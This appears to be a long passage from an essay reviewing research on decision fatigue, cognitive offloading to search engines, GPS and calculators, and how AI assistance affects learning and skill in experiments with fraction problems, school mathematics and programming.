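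*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) did find an effect. Twelve laboratories gave 1,775 people the Stroop task, in which you name the color a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself, which may name another color. The effect size was 0.10, or 0.16 without people who might have been answering at random.

Ego depletion may therefore exist in some form, but the effects are tiny. If two groups differ by 0.10 standard deviations and you pick one person at random from each, the person from the depleted group will do worse about 53% of the time. An assistant that spared someone the first task would hardly change how well she did the second.

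### Effort as an opportunity cost

But decision fatigue doesn't require a store of energy. Many psychologists now think of mental effort as an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else a person could be doing with her attention. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) base their account of decision fatigue on this idea in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. On their account, people who have been thinking hard for hours find further thinking more unpleasant and become less willing to do it.

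If Helen, the claims assessor who accepts whatever her assistant recommends, were less willing to make an effort but still able to, she might skim a dull claim at five o'clock and still read a suspicious one closely. If she had used up a limited store of willpower, she might do badly on both. The practical advice differs too, because if she were only less willing, a bonus for accuracy or a more interesting case could restore her effort even after just as many decisions.

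Andersson and colleagues turn the idea into a prediction with an economic theory called rational inattention. A nurse on a medical helpline could keep asking questions until she was certain how urgent a call was. Since each question costs effort, she stops at some point and relies partly on how she usually judges such calls. If she has only two ratings to choose from, the theory's standard formula gives the odds that she picks the right one (the probability that she does, divided by the probability that she doesn't):

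odds = (how often she uses the right rating ÷ how often she uses the other) × *e*^(*v*/*λ*)

Here *v* is how much better the right rating would be for this caller, and *λ* is how hard it is to get and process information. In an invented example, a nurse gives 40% of callers with chest pain the higher rating and 60% the lower one. This caller needs the higher one, and *v* is 2. If *λ* is 1, the odds that she gives it are about 4.9 to 1, or an 83% chance. If fatigue doubles *λ* to 2 while her habits stay the same, the chance falls to 64%. Tired nurses should therefore drift toward their usual ratings.

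### Scottish nurses before and after a break

Medical helplines are a good place to study decision fatigue because nurses take one difficult call after another all day. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), Julia Allan and her colleagues analyzed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses, more than a third of those at Scotland's NHS 24 helpline. For each call, they noted whether the nurse arranged for the patient to see another health professional the same day. Arranging this is the safest decision for the patient, but it also uses the most resources.

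The odds of a same-day referral rose by 5.5% with each call a nurse had taken since her last break. They rose by 49% on average between the end of one break and the start of the next. A nurse who referred half of her callers right after a break would refer about 60% of them right before the next one.

Neither the time since the start of the shift nor the total number of calls made a significant difference. If fatigue was responsible, a short break seems to have removed it. That doesn't help the case for an assistant that handles part of the work, since a break might do as well. Allan's team measured how cautious the nurses were, and cautious referrals sometimes save lives, so the extra referrals weren't necessarily mistakes.

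### Two fair comparisons in Sweden

Andersson and colleagues ran a preregistered test at 1177, a similar helpline in Sweden. Nurses there rate the urgency of each call from 0 (the patient can wait) to 4 (the patient needs care immediately). The researchers first explored 203,100 older records to find good ways to test for fatigue. A journal accepted their plan in May 2024, before they had access to the new data. The final sample contained 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

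Nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A plot of these figures would have looked like strong evidence of decision fatigue, but people who call a helpline at midnight may well be sicker than those who call in the morning, and their local clinic will be closed.

To get around this, the researchers used the afternoon hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on both shifts then take calls from the same pool of patients, in an order that none of them chooses. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked just over half an hour and handled about 4. Individual nurses work both shifts at different times, so it is unlikely that one shift attracts more cautious people.

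Second, the researchers compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. They used only busy periods, with at least five calls on each side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls. The mix of patients has little time to change between the two sets of calls.

These selections left 9,648 calls for the shift comparison and 4,940 for the analysis of breaks, so the main tests used far less data than the full sample contains.

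The first hypothesis was that tired nurses would more often choose their usual rating, the one each nurse gives most often for that kind of complaint. The second was that they would rate calls as more urgent, because a high rating is safe when a nurse doesn't want to investigate further. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor in favor of no effect, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if the hypothesized effect exists.

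| Test | Difference when nurses should be more tired | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rating, end of shift | Odds 7% higher | 6% lower to 20% higher | 67 |
| Usual rating, before a break | Odds 9% lower | 23% lower to 6% higher | 26 |
| Urgency, end of shift | *d* = 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Urgency, before a break | *d* = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat a factor above 10 as conclusive, and all four were above 22. Both differences around breaks were in the opposite direction to their prediction.

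### How strong is the null result?

The Bayes factors probably exaggerate the evidence that fatigue has no effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. Andersson and colleagues describe a model in which the possible effects have a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. Under a hypothesis that allows for such large effects, a small difference is very improbable, so the Bayes factor readily favors "no effect".

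This matters most for urgency at the end of a shift, when tired nurses gave slightly higher ratings. The rival hypothesis could instead be that fatigue raises urgency ratings by an amount that follows half a bell curve with a scale of 0.2 standard deviations. In a rough recalculation from the published estimate, the data are then about 1.4 times as probable under that hypothesis as under no effect, which is too weak to decide between the two.

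The intervals are more informative. They allow for a very small effect, but the interval for urgency at the end of a shift reaches only half the effect size of 0.2 that the researchers designed the study to detect. Seven hours of calls therefore did not change the nurses' urgency ratings by much.

Allan's team also found no effect of time since the start of the shift, so the Scottish and Swedish studies disagree only about breaks. The Scottish increase in referrals between breaks equals an effect size of about 0.22, while the Swedish interval for urgency before a break goes no higher than 0.02. The Swedish test compares several calls on each side of a break, which would dilute a change that builds up call by call, but the gap is still large.

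The evidence about breaks is also the weaker part of the Swedish study. It includes only 77 nurses, and the researchers had no record of when people rested. They inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so half an hour of paperwork could count as a rest.

Allan reviewed the Swedish study for Communications Psychology, and the journal's *Peer Review File* contains her comments. Before the researchers had the new data, they planned to count gaps of up to an hour as breaks. Allan and her colleague Mona Maier suggested 40 minutes, to keep out more of the paperwork, and the Swedish team agreed. When the results came in, Allan wrote that they justified the conclusions. Her judgment makes the result more credible because the study was testing her own best-known finding.

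She also asked whether the Swedish nurses used decision-support software, as nurses on the comparable British service do. They did, and Andersson and colleagues list this as a limit of their study because they had no data on how the nurses used it. The software may keep a tired nurse's ratings steady by taking her through the same questions at the end of a shift as at the start. If so, the study shows that nurses with a decision aid don't get noticeably worse over the day, but people who decide without one might still get worse. The researchers also didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt.

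### The studies that do find an effect

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of their tests for decision fatigue. Chance alone would produce significant results in only about 5% of tests, so it doesn't explain these results. Fatigue may not be the cause, though, because the mix of patients can change over the day, as it seems to have done on the Swedish helpline. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently. Positive results are easier to find if either more or fewer prescriptions can count as a sign of it.

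The best of these studies predict a direction in advance. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analyzed 262,456 appointments with Australian family doctors. The researchers expected tired doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, since many patients ask for them and refusing takes effort. They also expected fewer prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, and for osteoporosis drugs, because a doctor has to think of these herself and persuade the patient. After 15 more patients, the odds of prescribing were 8.7% higher for antibiotics, 21.9% lower for statins and 25% lower for osteoporosis drugs. The researchers had also predicted more prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, but found no clear change for opioids and a small fall for benzodiazepines.

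Allan, who also worked on this study, argued in her review of the Swedish paper that there is no obvious reason for patients who need statins to come early in the day. Her challenge is reasonable, and the Australian team adjusted for patients' age and sex. But people coming for a routine check may book the first appointments of the day, and people with a sudden infection may get the last. The Australian data can't rule this out because they have no equivalent of two shifts sharing the same patients.

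Some of the Swedish researchers had earlier reported decision fatigue. In 2019, Linköping University announced that surgeons at an orthopedic clinic scheduled operations for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift but 21.7% of those they saw near the end. The study covered eight surgeons and 848 appointments. The same group then used a stricter design to look for an effect half as large on the helpline and did not find it.

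Andersson and colleagues accept that there may be a weaker effect, or one limited to certain kinds of work. The parole data and the Australian prescriptions are both reasons to keep looking. But the effect has tended to be smaller in better comparisons, so a large effect on decisions in general now seems unlikely.

### Taking decisions away

The assumption that fewer decisions lead to better ones therefore cannot justify using an assistant. Ruth, the assessor who still makes up her own mind, might decide 40 claims a day, 25 of them routine. If an assistant decided the routine claims, her employer might expect her to judge the other 15 more accurately. The Swedish results give little reason to expect this, and her day could become harder if the routine claims had been giving her a rest.

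The company could find out by letting the assistant settle the routine claims on randomly chosen days. It would then compare how accurately Ruth judged the difficult claims on days with and without that help. For a fair comparison, it would have to give her the same number of difficult claims on both kinds of day. It should also ask her each evening how tired she is, because her accuracy won't show that.

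Even if Ruth's accuracy stayed the same, she would benefit from going home less tired, because tiredness is unpleasant in itself and part of decision burden. Andersson and colleagues similarly say they dispute the supposed effects of fatigue on behavior, not the experience of it or the harm it may do to workers. Ruth's relief also depends on what happens to the time she saves. If she spends it on an unhurried lunch, she is probably better off, but if her manager fills it with 25 more difficult claims, she may end the day more tired than before.

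## Search engines, satellite navigation and memory

Research on choice and fatigue rarely compares people who have relied on an aid with people who haven't, so it offers little evidence on whether an assistant would leave Helen less able to judge a claim alone. Research on older aids is more useful. People have had search engines, satellite navigation and pocket calculators for decades, and researchers have tested what users remember and what they can do without these aids.

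### The Google effect

The best-known study is *Google effects on memory* (2011), in which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner report four experiments. People typed trivia statements into a computer and later recalled fewer of them if they had expected it to save the statements than if they had expected it to delete them. They remembered where the computer had put the information better than the information itself. Wegner had earlier described how people who are close to each other divide up remembering, so that each remembers some things and, for the rest, needs to know only who knows them. On this view, people now rely on the internet in the same way.

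In the first of the four experiments, Harvard students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colors of words on a screen. They were slower to name the colors of computer words such as "Google" than of other words, especially after hard questions. The researchers inferred that a hard question makes people think of looking up the answer, but this experiment didn't test memory for saved information.

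The Social Sciences Replication Project repeated this experiment. The project covered 21 studies from Nature and Science, and took each paper's first experiment to report a significant effect (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, 2018). With 234 people, the project found no significant slowing. It did not test whether people forget what a computer has saved.

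The replication also differed from the original, in which each student memorized a new six-digit number before every word. In the replication, people held one number in mind for a whole series of words. Sparrow and her colleagues hadn't answered requests for their materials, and Sparrow explained the original procedure only after the replication. Camerer and colleagues thought it implausible that the difference had changed the result, but couldn't rule it out.

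A team in Berlin then repeated the experiment with a new number before every word, and replaced dated terms such as "Altavista" with current ones they had tested beforehand. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports the results for 89 people. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the color of an internet word and 825 for other words, with no sign of the predicted delay. The data were about five times as probable if the effect didn't exist as if it did. Yet 57 of the 78 people who answered a follow-up question said they would normally look up a hard question online. People can evidently rely on the internet without it affecting how fast they name colors.

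Margondai and colleagues write that parts of the 2011 study have repeatedly failed to replicate, and they cite it only as history. That is fair for the color-naming experiment, but the memory result has replicated better. In two later experiments, people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked. Sensibly, they remembered both about equally well when the practice round showed that the computer lost files.

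The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons and reported a moderate average effect of frequent internet searching. We can't use that average to estimate how much less people remember when they expect to find something again, because it combines very different outcomes, including brain activity, confidence and performance on reading tests. The individual effect sizes range from −0.85 to 4.38, and the meta-analysis left out unpublished studies.

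The effect also probably has little to do with Google. The Psychologist pointed out in 2011 that the experiments didn't involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result. Later work with pen and paper supports this. In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing in children*, Goldberg and Magen had 40 children aged 10 and 11 and 40 adults write down lists of 20 words, and concluded that children, like adults, do less to memorize what they have written down. If writing a shopping list affects memory in the same way as using a search engine, the Google effect alone is not much reason for alarm.

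### Faster copying and weaker memory

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) measured both what people gain from offloading and what they forget. In each of three preregistered experiments, 172 students copied arrangements of pictures on a tablet, with the original and the copy never visible at the same time. Students could memorize several pictures before switching to the copy, or they could offload by repeatedly going back to look at the original, which takes less memory.

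In the first experiment, each of the 20 arrangements had 12 pictures. Half the students could see the original whenever they wanted without waiting, while the others had to wait two seconds each time. Students who didn't have to wait looked 3.6 times per arrangement on average, compared with 2.3 times for those who did. Even excluding the waits, the students with no delay finished sooner, in 49 seconds instead of 55, and they made no more errors.

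The students then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had looked back more often placed 5.9 of the 12 pictures correctly on average, compared with 7.1 for the others (an effect size of about 0.4). Students could have used the two-second waits to rehearse the pictures, which might explain the difference. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that the number of looks mattered more than the waiting, but it can't fully rule out rehearsal. Their third experiment is more convincing because nobody in it had to wait.

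Between the copying and the surprise test, the students did two other short-term memory tasks, with patterns of colored squares and sequences of locations. Both groups did equally well on these. The students who offloaded more had stored less about the pictures, but were no worse at remembering new things. A single session is too short for much skill to fade.

### When people know a test is coming

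In the second experiment, the researchers told half the students in advance about the memory test. These students looked back less often, took three to four seconds longer per arrangement and placed about one more picture correctly out of eight. They seem to have given up some of the speed to remember more.

This didn't happen again in the third experiment when students could look as often as they liked. Those who knew about the test looked back just as often as those who didn't, and remembered about as much. But when the researchers made other students offload as much as possible, by letting them copy only one picture at a time, a warning about the test made a large difference.

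| How students copied the pictures | Knew about the test? | Seconds per arrangement | Pictures in the right place, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | No | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| As they liked | Yes | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| One at a time | No | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One at a time | Yes | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Without a warning, students who copied one picture at a time placed 2.9 fewer pictures correctly than those who copied as they liked. The warning reduced that gap by 2.3 pictures. It only partly restored their performance on a simpler measure, whether they could tell which pictures they had seen.

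Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that the warned students used the mental capacity freed by offloading to memorize the pictures. A simpler explanation may be that they spent ten more seconds on each arrangement, which is more than the seven seconds that copying one at a time had saved the unwarned students. The times varied a lot, so the comparison is rough, but it seems that students could either work faster or remember more, not both.

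Offloading can also hide differences between people. According to *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading* (2026), people's scores on memory tasks are closer together when they can offload. Similarly, an employer who sees only aided work may find it hard to tell Ruth's ability from Helen's.

### Using the freed capacity

Whitehead's argument works only if people can use the thinking they save. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that they sometimes can. Students studied a list of words in one file, either saved the file or closed it without saving, then studied a second file. They remembered more words from the second file when they had saved the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. A second experiment with 48 other students had the same result. Psychologists call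 this effect saving-enhanced memory.

The benefit disappeared when students had reason to think the saved file might be lost. It also disappeared when the first file held only two words instead of eight, Scientific American reported. Both results suggest that the students did better because saving let them stop holding the first list in mind, which helps little when the list is only two words long.

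This supports Whitehead, though on a small scale. The students got the second list immediately and had nothing to do except study it. At work, Helen has to decide what to do with the capacity she saves, and she may just get through more claims. The finding also depends on trust in the computer, whether or not that trust is justified. If Helen wrongly believes that the assistant has checked a signature, she will be free to think about something else even though nobody has checked it.

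### Overrating what you know

Research on search engines gives some reason to doubt that Helen would notice if she were losing her judgment. In *Searching for explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people look up explanations online while others worked without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about those topics.

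Gong and Yang's meta-analysis includes this work in a group of studies with an average effect size of 0.56. The 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 1.28, so the average could be zero. Another group of studies, on how highly people rate their own intelligence and memory, has an average of 0.91 (95% interval 0.23 to 1.59). Both intervals are very wide, and neither average is a replication of the 2015 experiments.

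The 2015 result suggests that people find it hard to tell what they know from what they can look up. It is not evidence of lost capacity, because a few minutes of searching can't have destroyed anyone's ability to explain things. But if people do confuse the two, Helen could lose much of her skill and sincerely say that she still has it. The company could check by asking her to predict her score on 20 claims without the assistant, then having her assess them without it. Any gap between her prediction and her score would show how far to trust her own account.

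### Drivers who rely on GPS

Satellite navigation can be used to study effects over years. Earlier experiments found that people learn less about a route when GPS guides them. This resembles the Google effect, since the driver doesn't memorize directions the device will give her again next time. It would be more serious if years of using GPS made her worse at learning any new place.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed each driver to estimate their total hours of past GPS use, then tested everyone without GPS in two virtual mazes. One maze had eight paths leading out from a center, surrounded by mountains, trees and boulders. Drivers first collected objects from four paths while barriers blocked the others. The barriers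 were then removed, and drivers had to find the objects on the remaining four paths. Afterward they drew a map and explained how they had remembered the way.

Drivers who had used GPS for more hours tended to notice fewer landmarks and draw less accurate maps. The correlations were −0.26 and −0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. But they learned to find objects about as quickly as drivers who had used GPS less.

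These relationships are weak, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Because the researchers had predicted that GPS would do harm, they used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. Under the usual two-sided test, a correlation in a group of 50 has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and no correlation with lifetime GPS use did. The researchers also compared 11 measures of navigation with three measures of GPS use, and nine of the 33 correlations were significant by the one-sided test. That is more than you would expect from chance if the measures were independent, but they overlap a good deal, so the nine results aren't nine separate pieces of evidence.

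About three years later, the researchers invited all the drivers back. This follow-up was unplanned, many of the drivers had moved away or couldn't be reached, and only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more since the first visit showed a steeper decline in their maps (a correlation of −0.52) and came to use fewer landmarks. But in a group this small, one or two unusual drivers can produce a correlation of that size, and several other measures showed no clear change. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions, though they consider a causal effect likely.

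The study's main argument for causation is that heavy GPS users didn't think they had a worse sense of direction. It reasons that people who turned to GPS because they were poor navigators should have rated themselves lower. In the full group, self-rated sense of direction was almost unrelated to hours of GPS use. At the follow-up, though, the estimated correlation between the change in drivers' ratings and their GPS use had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any correlation.

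A more serious problem with the argument is that self-rated sense of direction had no clear relationship with performance in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, drivers who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse on part of the final test. Ratings that track ability this poorly can't show that heavy users started out as good navigators, but they add to the evidence that people are bad judges of what they can do unaided.

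*How is GPS used?* (2024) lists several other studies in which people who relied more on GPS were worse at learning the layout of new places or more anxious about finding their way. One explanation is that these people don't practice navigating on their own. But anxious people and poor navigators may also have more reason to use GPS. To separate these explanations, researchers could pay randomly chosen drivers to go without spoken directions for several months, and test everyone in unfamiliar places before and after.

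Even a modest loss could matter where failures are dangerous. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. The most direct route on a GPS may not be safe there, and a traveler who can't manage without the device may die if it breaks.

### Calculators in the classroom

Calculators mostly didn't cause the loss of ability that many people feared. According to Margondai and colleagues, two meta-analyses of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' ability to carry out calculations and to solve problems. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54.

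That summary leaves out whether the students took the tests with calculators, and a better score with a calculator is only a gain in aided performance. Ellington found that both kinds of skill improved when students had calculators in lessons and in tests. When students took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but having used them in lessons did not hinder the students. Hembree and Dessart likewise found that students who used calculators alongside traditional teaching kept their paper-and-pencil skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to harm basic skills.

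So the evidence for better unaided skill is less clear than the summary implies, but the evidence against a general loss is good. This evidence is also more relevant to lost capacity than the GPS correlations, because it compares students who used the tool with students who didn't.

The teaching probably explains much of this. A student with a calculator still has arithmetic lessons and a teacher who notices when she can't multiply, while a driver with GPS gets no lessons in finding her way. The exception fits too, since fourth graders are still learning basic operations and have less skill to fall back on. A calculator also leaves the student to decide which numbers to divide, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. Experiments that give people an AI for fraction problems and then take it away are therefore a better guide to the effects of chatbots.

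Margondai and colleagues also mention a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This makes it hard to believe that everyday technology greatly damages the mind in general. But people whose memory is failing may stop using their devices, so the association isn't good evidence that the devices protect anyone.

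### Moved elsewhere or gone

Suppose Helen can't remember why she approved a claim last week but can find the file in ten seconds. The information is stored on the computer, so she has lost very little as long as the computer works. Similarly, she may have stopped checking invoices because the assistant does it, but she has lost the ability only if she can't check them even when she knows she has to.

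Taking the assistant away without warning doesn't distinguish relief from lost capacity. In the picture experiment, students who had copied one picture at a time did much worse when the test was a surprise than when they knew about it, although they had offloaded just as much. People who unexpectedly lose their notes also do worse than people who relied on memory from the start, according to *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025). Their memory may be as good as anyone's, but they had no chance to memorize the notes.

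In a fairer withdrawal test, Helen would know a week ahead that she had to work alone, and she would assess claims she had never seen. If she does as well as similar assessors who never had the assistant, or catches up after a few days of practice, she has kept her capacity to do the work. If she is still behind after weeks of practice, she has lost capacity. The GPS study meets part of this standard, because the mazes were new and the drivers knew they had no help. But it didn't control who used GPS or check whether practice would have closed the gap.

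The company may still want to know how Helen would do without warning, because a system failure won't give her a week to prepare. A surprise test is the right way to measure that risk. If she does badly on it, she might need only a printed copy of the current files, while a bad result after warning and practice would mean she needs retraining.

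## Fraction problems with an AI that is then taken away

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran three withdrawal tests of a chatbot with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In sessions of about 15 minutes, people practiced a task with or without an AI and then did three more problems alone. Because the researchers assigned the AI at random, their results are better evidence of cause than the GPS study's.

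### Twelve problems with help, three without

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems for a flat $2.60. The problems progressed from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The instructions said the AI would be unavailable for some problems but didn't say which, and it disappeared after problem 12.

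The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 74%, an effect size of −0.45. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the control group.

These figures exclude anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, a cutoff meant to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, and anyone who failed an attention check. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because someone who couldn't add two fractions could still get all 12 right by asking the AI.

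Random assignment should have made the two groups similar. If it did, about 50 people in the AI group would have failed the same exclusion rule without help. About 44 of them stayed in, making up almost a quarter of the 185 people whose results counted. If those 44 solved 10% of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved about 72%, nearly as many as the controls. If the 44 skipped half of the final problems, the others skipped about 11%, the same as the controls. Nobody knows how the 44 actually did, so the exclusions may explain only part of the gap, but they could explain nearly all of it.

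### A fairer comparison

Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and designed the second experiment to fix it. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used this pretest to exclude 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The rest did 11 practice problems and then three alone.

This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%, an effect size of −0.20 (95% interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, but the difference was not significant. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group still solved fewer, 78% compared with 85%.

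The gap is therefore probably real, but about a third the size of the first one. Six percentage points on three problems means one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports count as sports, and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. People answered one question as a pretest, then five with or without the AI, then three alone. The AI group got 76% of the last three right, and the control group got 89%. The effect size was −0.42, with a wide interval of −0.73 to −0.11 because only 168 people were left after exclusions.

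The table shows the outcomes of the final problems in each experiment. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two. In the reading experiment, answers given in under five seconds counted as skips because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

| Experiment and group | Solved | Skipped | Tried but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment, AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
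| Fractions, first experiment, controls | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment, AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Fractions, second experiment, controls | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading, AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading, controls | 89% | 1% | 10% |

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers. This group did worst on the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications did about as well as the controls.

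| How people used the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Controls, who had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is not. People who had the AI and ignored it (third row) scored 12 points higher than the controls, who never had it. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or keener from the start. The pretest had shown no clear difference between the groups, but three easy problems are a crude measure of ability. The people who asked for answers scored 12 points below the controls, and hidden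 differences of the same size in the other direction could account for that whole deficit.

A better approach is to randomize something that affects how often people ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with an AI that charged either a low or a high cost per request, and then alone again. A third group never had the AI. The low-cost group made 6.7 requests on average and the high-cost group made 3.3. Between the first and last rounds, correct answers per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-cost group and 1.32 in the low-cost group. That is the order you would expect if asking less helps people learn, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the low-cost group and the group without AI was significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level.

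### Lost skill, missed practice or less effort?

A low score without the tool can mean that people lost a skill, never learned it, tried less or were unsettled by the tool's removal. Lost skill is the least likely explanation for the fraction results. The participants were adults who had studied fractions at school years before, and 11 problems with a chatbot seem unlikely to have undone that. People who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on their own pretest, but two of the three final problems had more than one step, while all the pretest problems had only one.

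Missed practice explains the results better. The controls worked through every problem themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. This was unusually good preparation for the final problems, which are listed in the paper's appendix. One of them, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem, and another reused the sum 2/3 + 1/4. Someone who had worked this out ten minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. The same may be true of the reading questions. People don't lose the ability to read in fifteen minutes, but answering five questions in the same format probably makes the next three easier.

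People also seem to have tried less. Skipped problems make up about half of the gap in all three experiments, although the difference in skipping wasn't significant in the second. Hurrying may also explain some of the wrong answers. The researchers had told everyone that pay did not depend on correct answers, so after a run of instant answers, doing a long calculation for no reward may have seemed pointless. That is a real change in behavior, but it may not carry over to an exam or a job, where people have a reason to get things right.

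The experiments also cannot rule out that losing the AI disrupted people's work. In the second experiment, the control group lost a sidebar, but it held only three worked examples they had already seen, so losing it was hardly comparable to losing a tool that had been doing the work. The session ended after three more problems, too soon to see whether the AI group would have recovered.

Separating missed practice from direct harm would require a third group that spends the ten minutes watching a film. If the AI users then did as well as the film group, the AI would only have replaced practice. If they did worse, using it would have harmed them in some other way, perhaps by making effort feel less worthwhile. The distinction matters for people who would never have practiced. Someone who asks a chatbot to halve a recipe she wouldn't have worked out herself misses no practice, but using the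 chatbot would still harm her if it made her give up sooner on the next problem.

### Four rounds of school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested longer use with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Some practiced mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version that teachers helped design, and a control group had only their notes and textbook. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the students completed four rounds, each with a 90-minute session on a different topic and a test without AI.

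During practice, students with the plain version scored 48% higher than the controls, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the tests, the plain group scored 17% lower than the controls, so a student who would have scored 60 out of 100 would get about 50. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but it didn't raise test scores above those of the controls, so there was no sign that its students had learned more.

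According to The Hechinger Report, students did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less, and those with the tutoring version believed they had done significantly better on the test when they hadn't. If the school had relied on a survey, it would have seen no problem with the plain version and a clear benefit from the tutoring version.

PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the plain version also made mistakes, which students copied without understanding them. Some of the harm may therefore have come from learning wrong methods. That can't explain the results of the fraction experiments, where the AI had the correct solutions. But a lack of incentive is a less convincing explanation for the classroom results, since students taking a test in class probably have more reason to try than strangers working for a flat fee.

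These lessons reviewed material the class had already covered, so a low score could reflect forgetting, missed practice or both. The experiment ran longer than Liu and colleagues' did, but each topic got only one session.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the first eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study relies on differences in how easily students could give a problem to an AI and in whether anyone was supervising them, rather than on assigning students to use AI. Those differences could be related to other changes in how students work, so the evidence about cause is weaker than in the classroom experiment, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

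### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults learning something they might use at work. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz about the library.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The effect size was 0.74, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work).

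These programmers can't have lost knowledge of a library they had never used, so this is a failure to learn. The people without AI may have learned more partly because they ran into more errors. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that these errors apparently helped them understand the library's main concepts. The AI group had less to debug, which would also explain the gap in debugging.

The people who used the AI finished in about 23 minutes on average and the others in about 25, which is not a significant difference. A programmer might reasonably accept learning less about a library she will never use again if it saves her an hour, but two minutes is too little to justify it.

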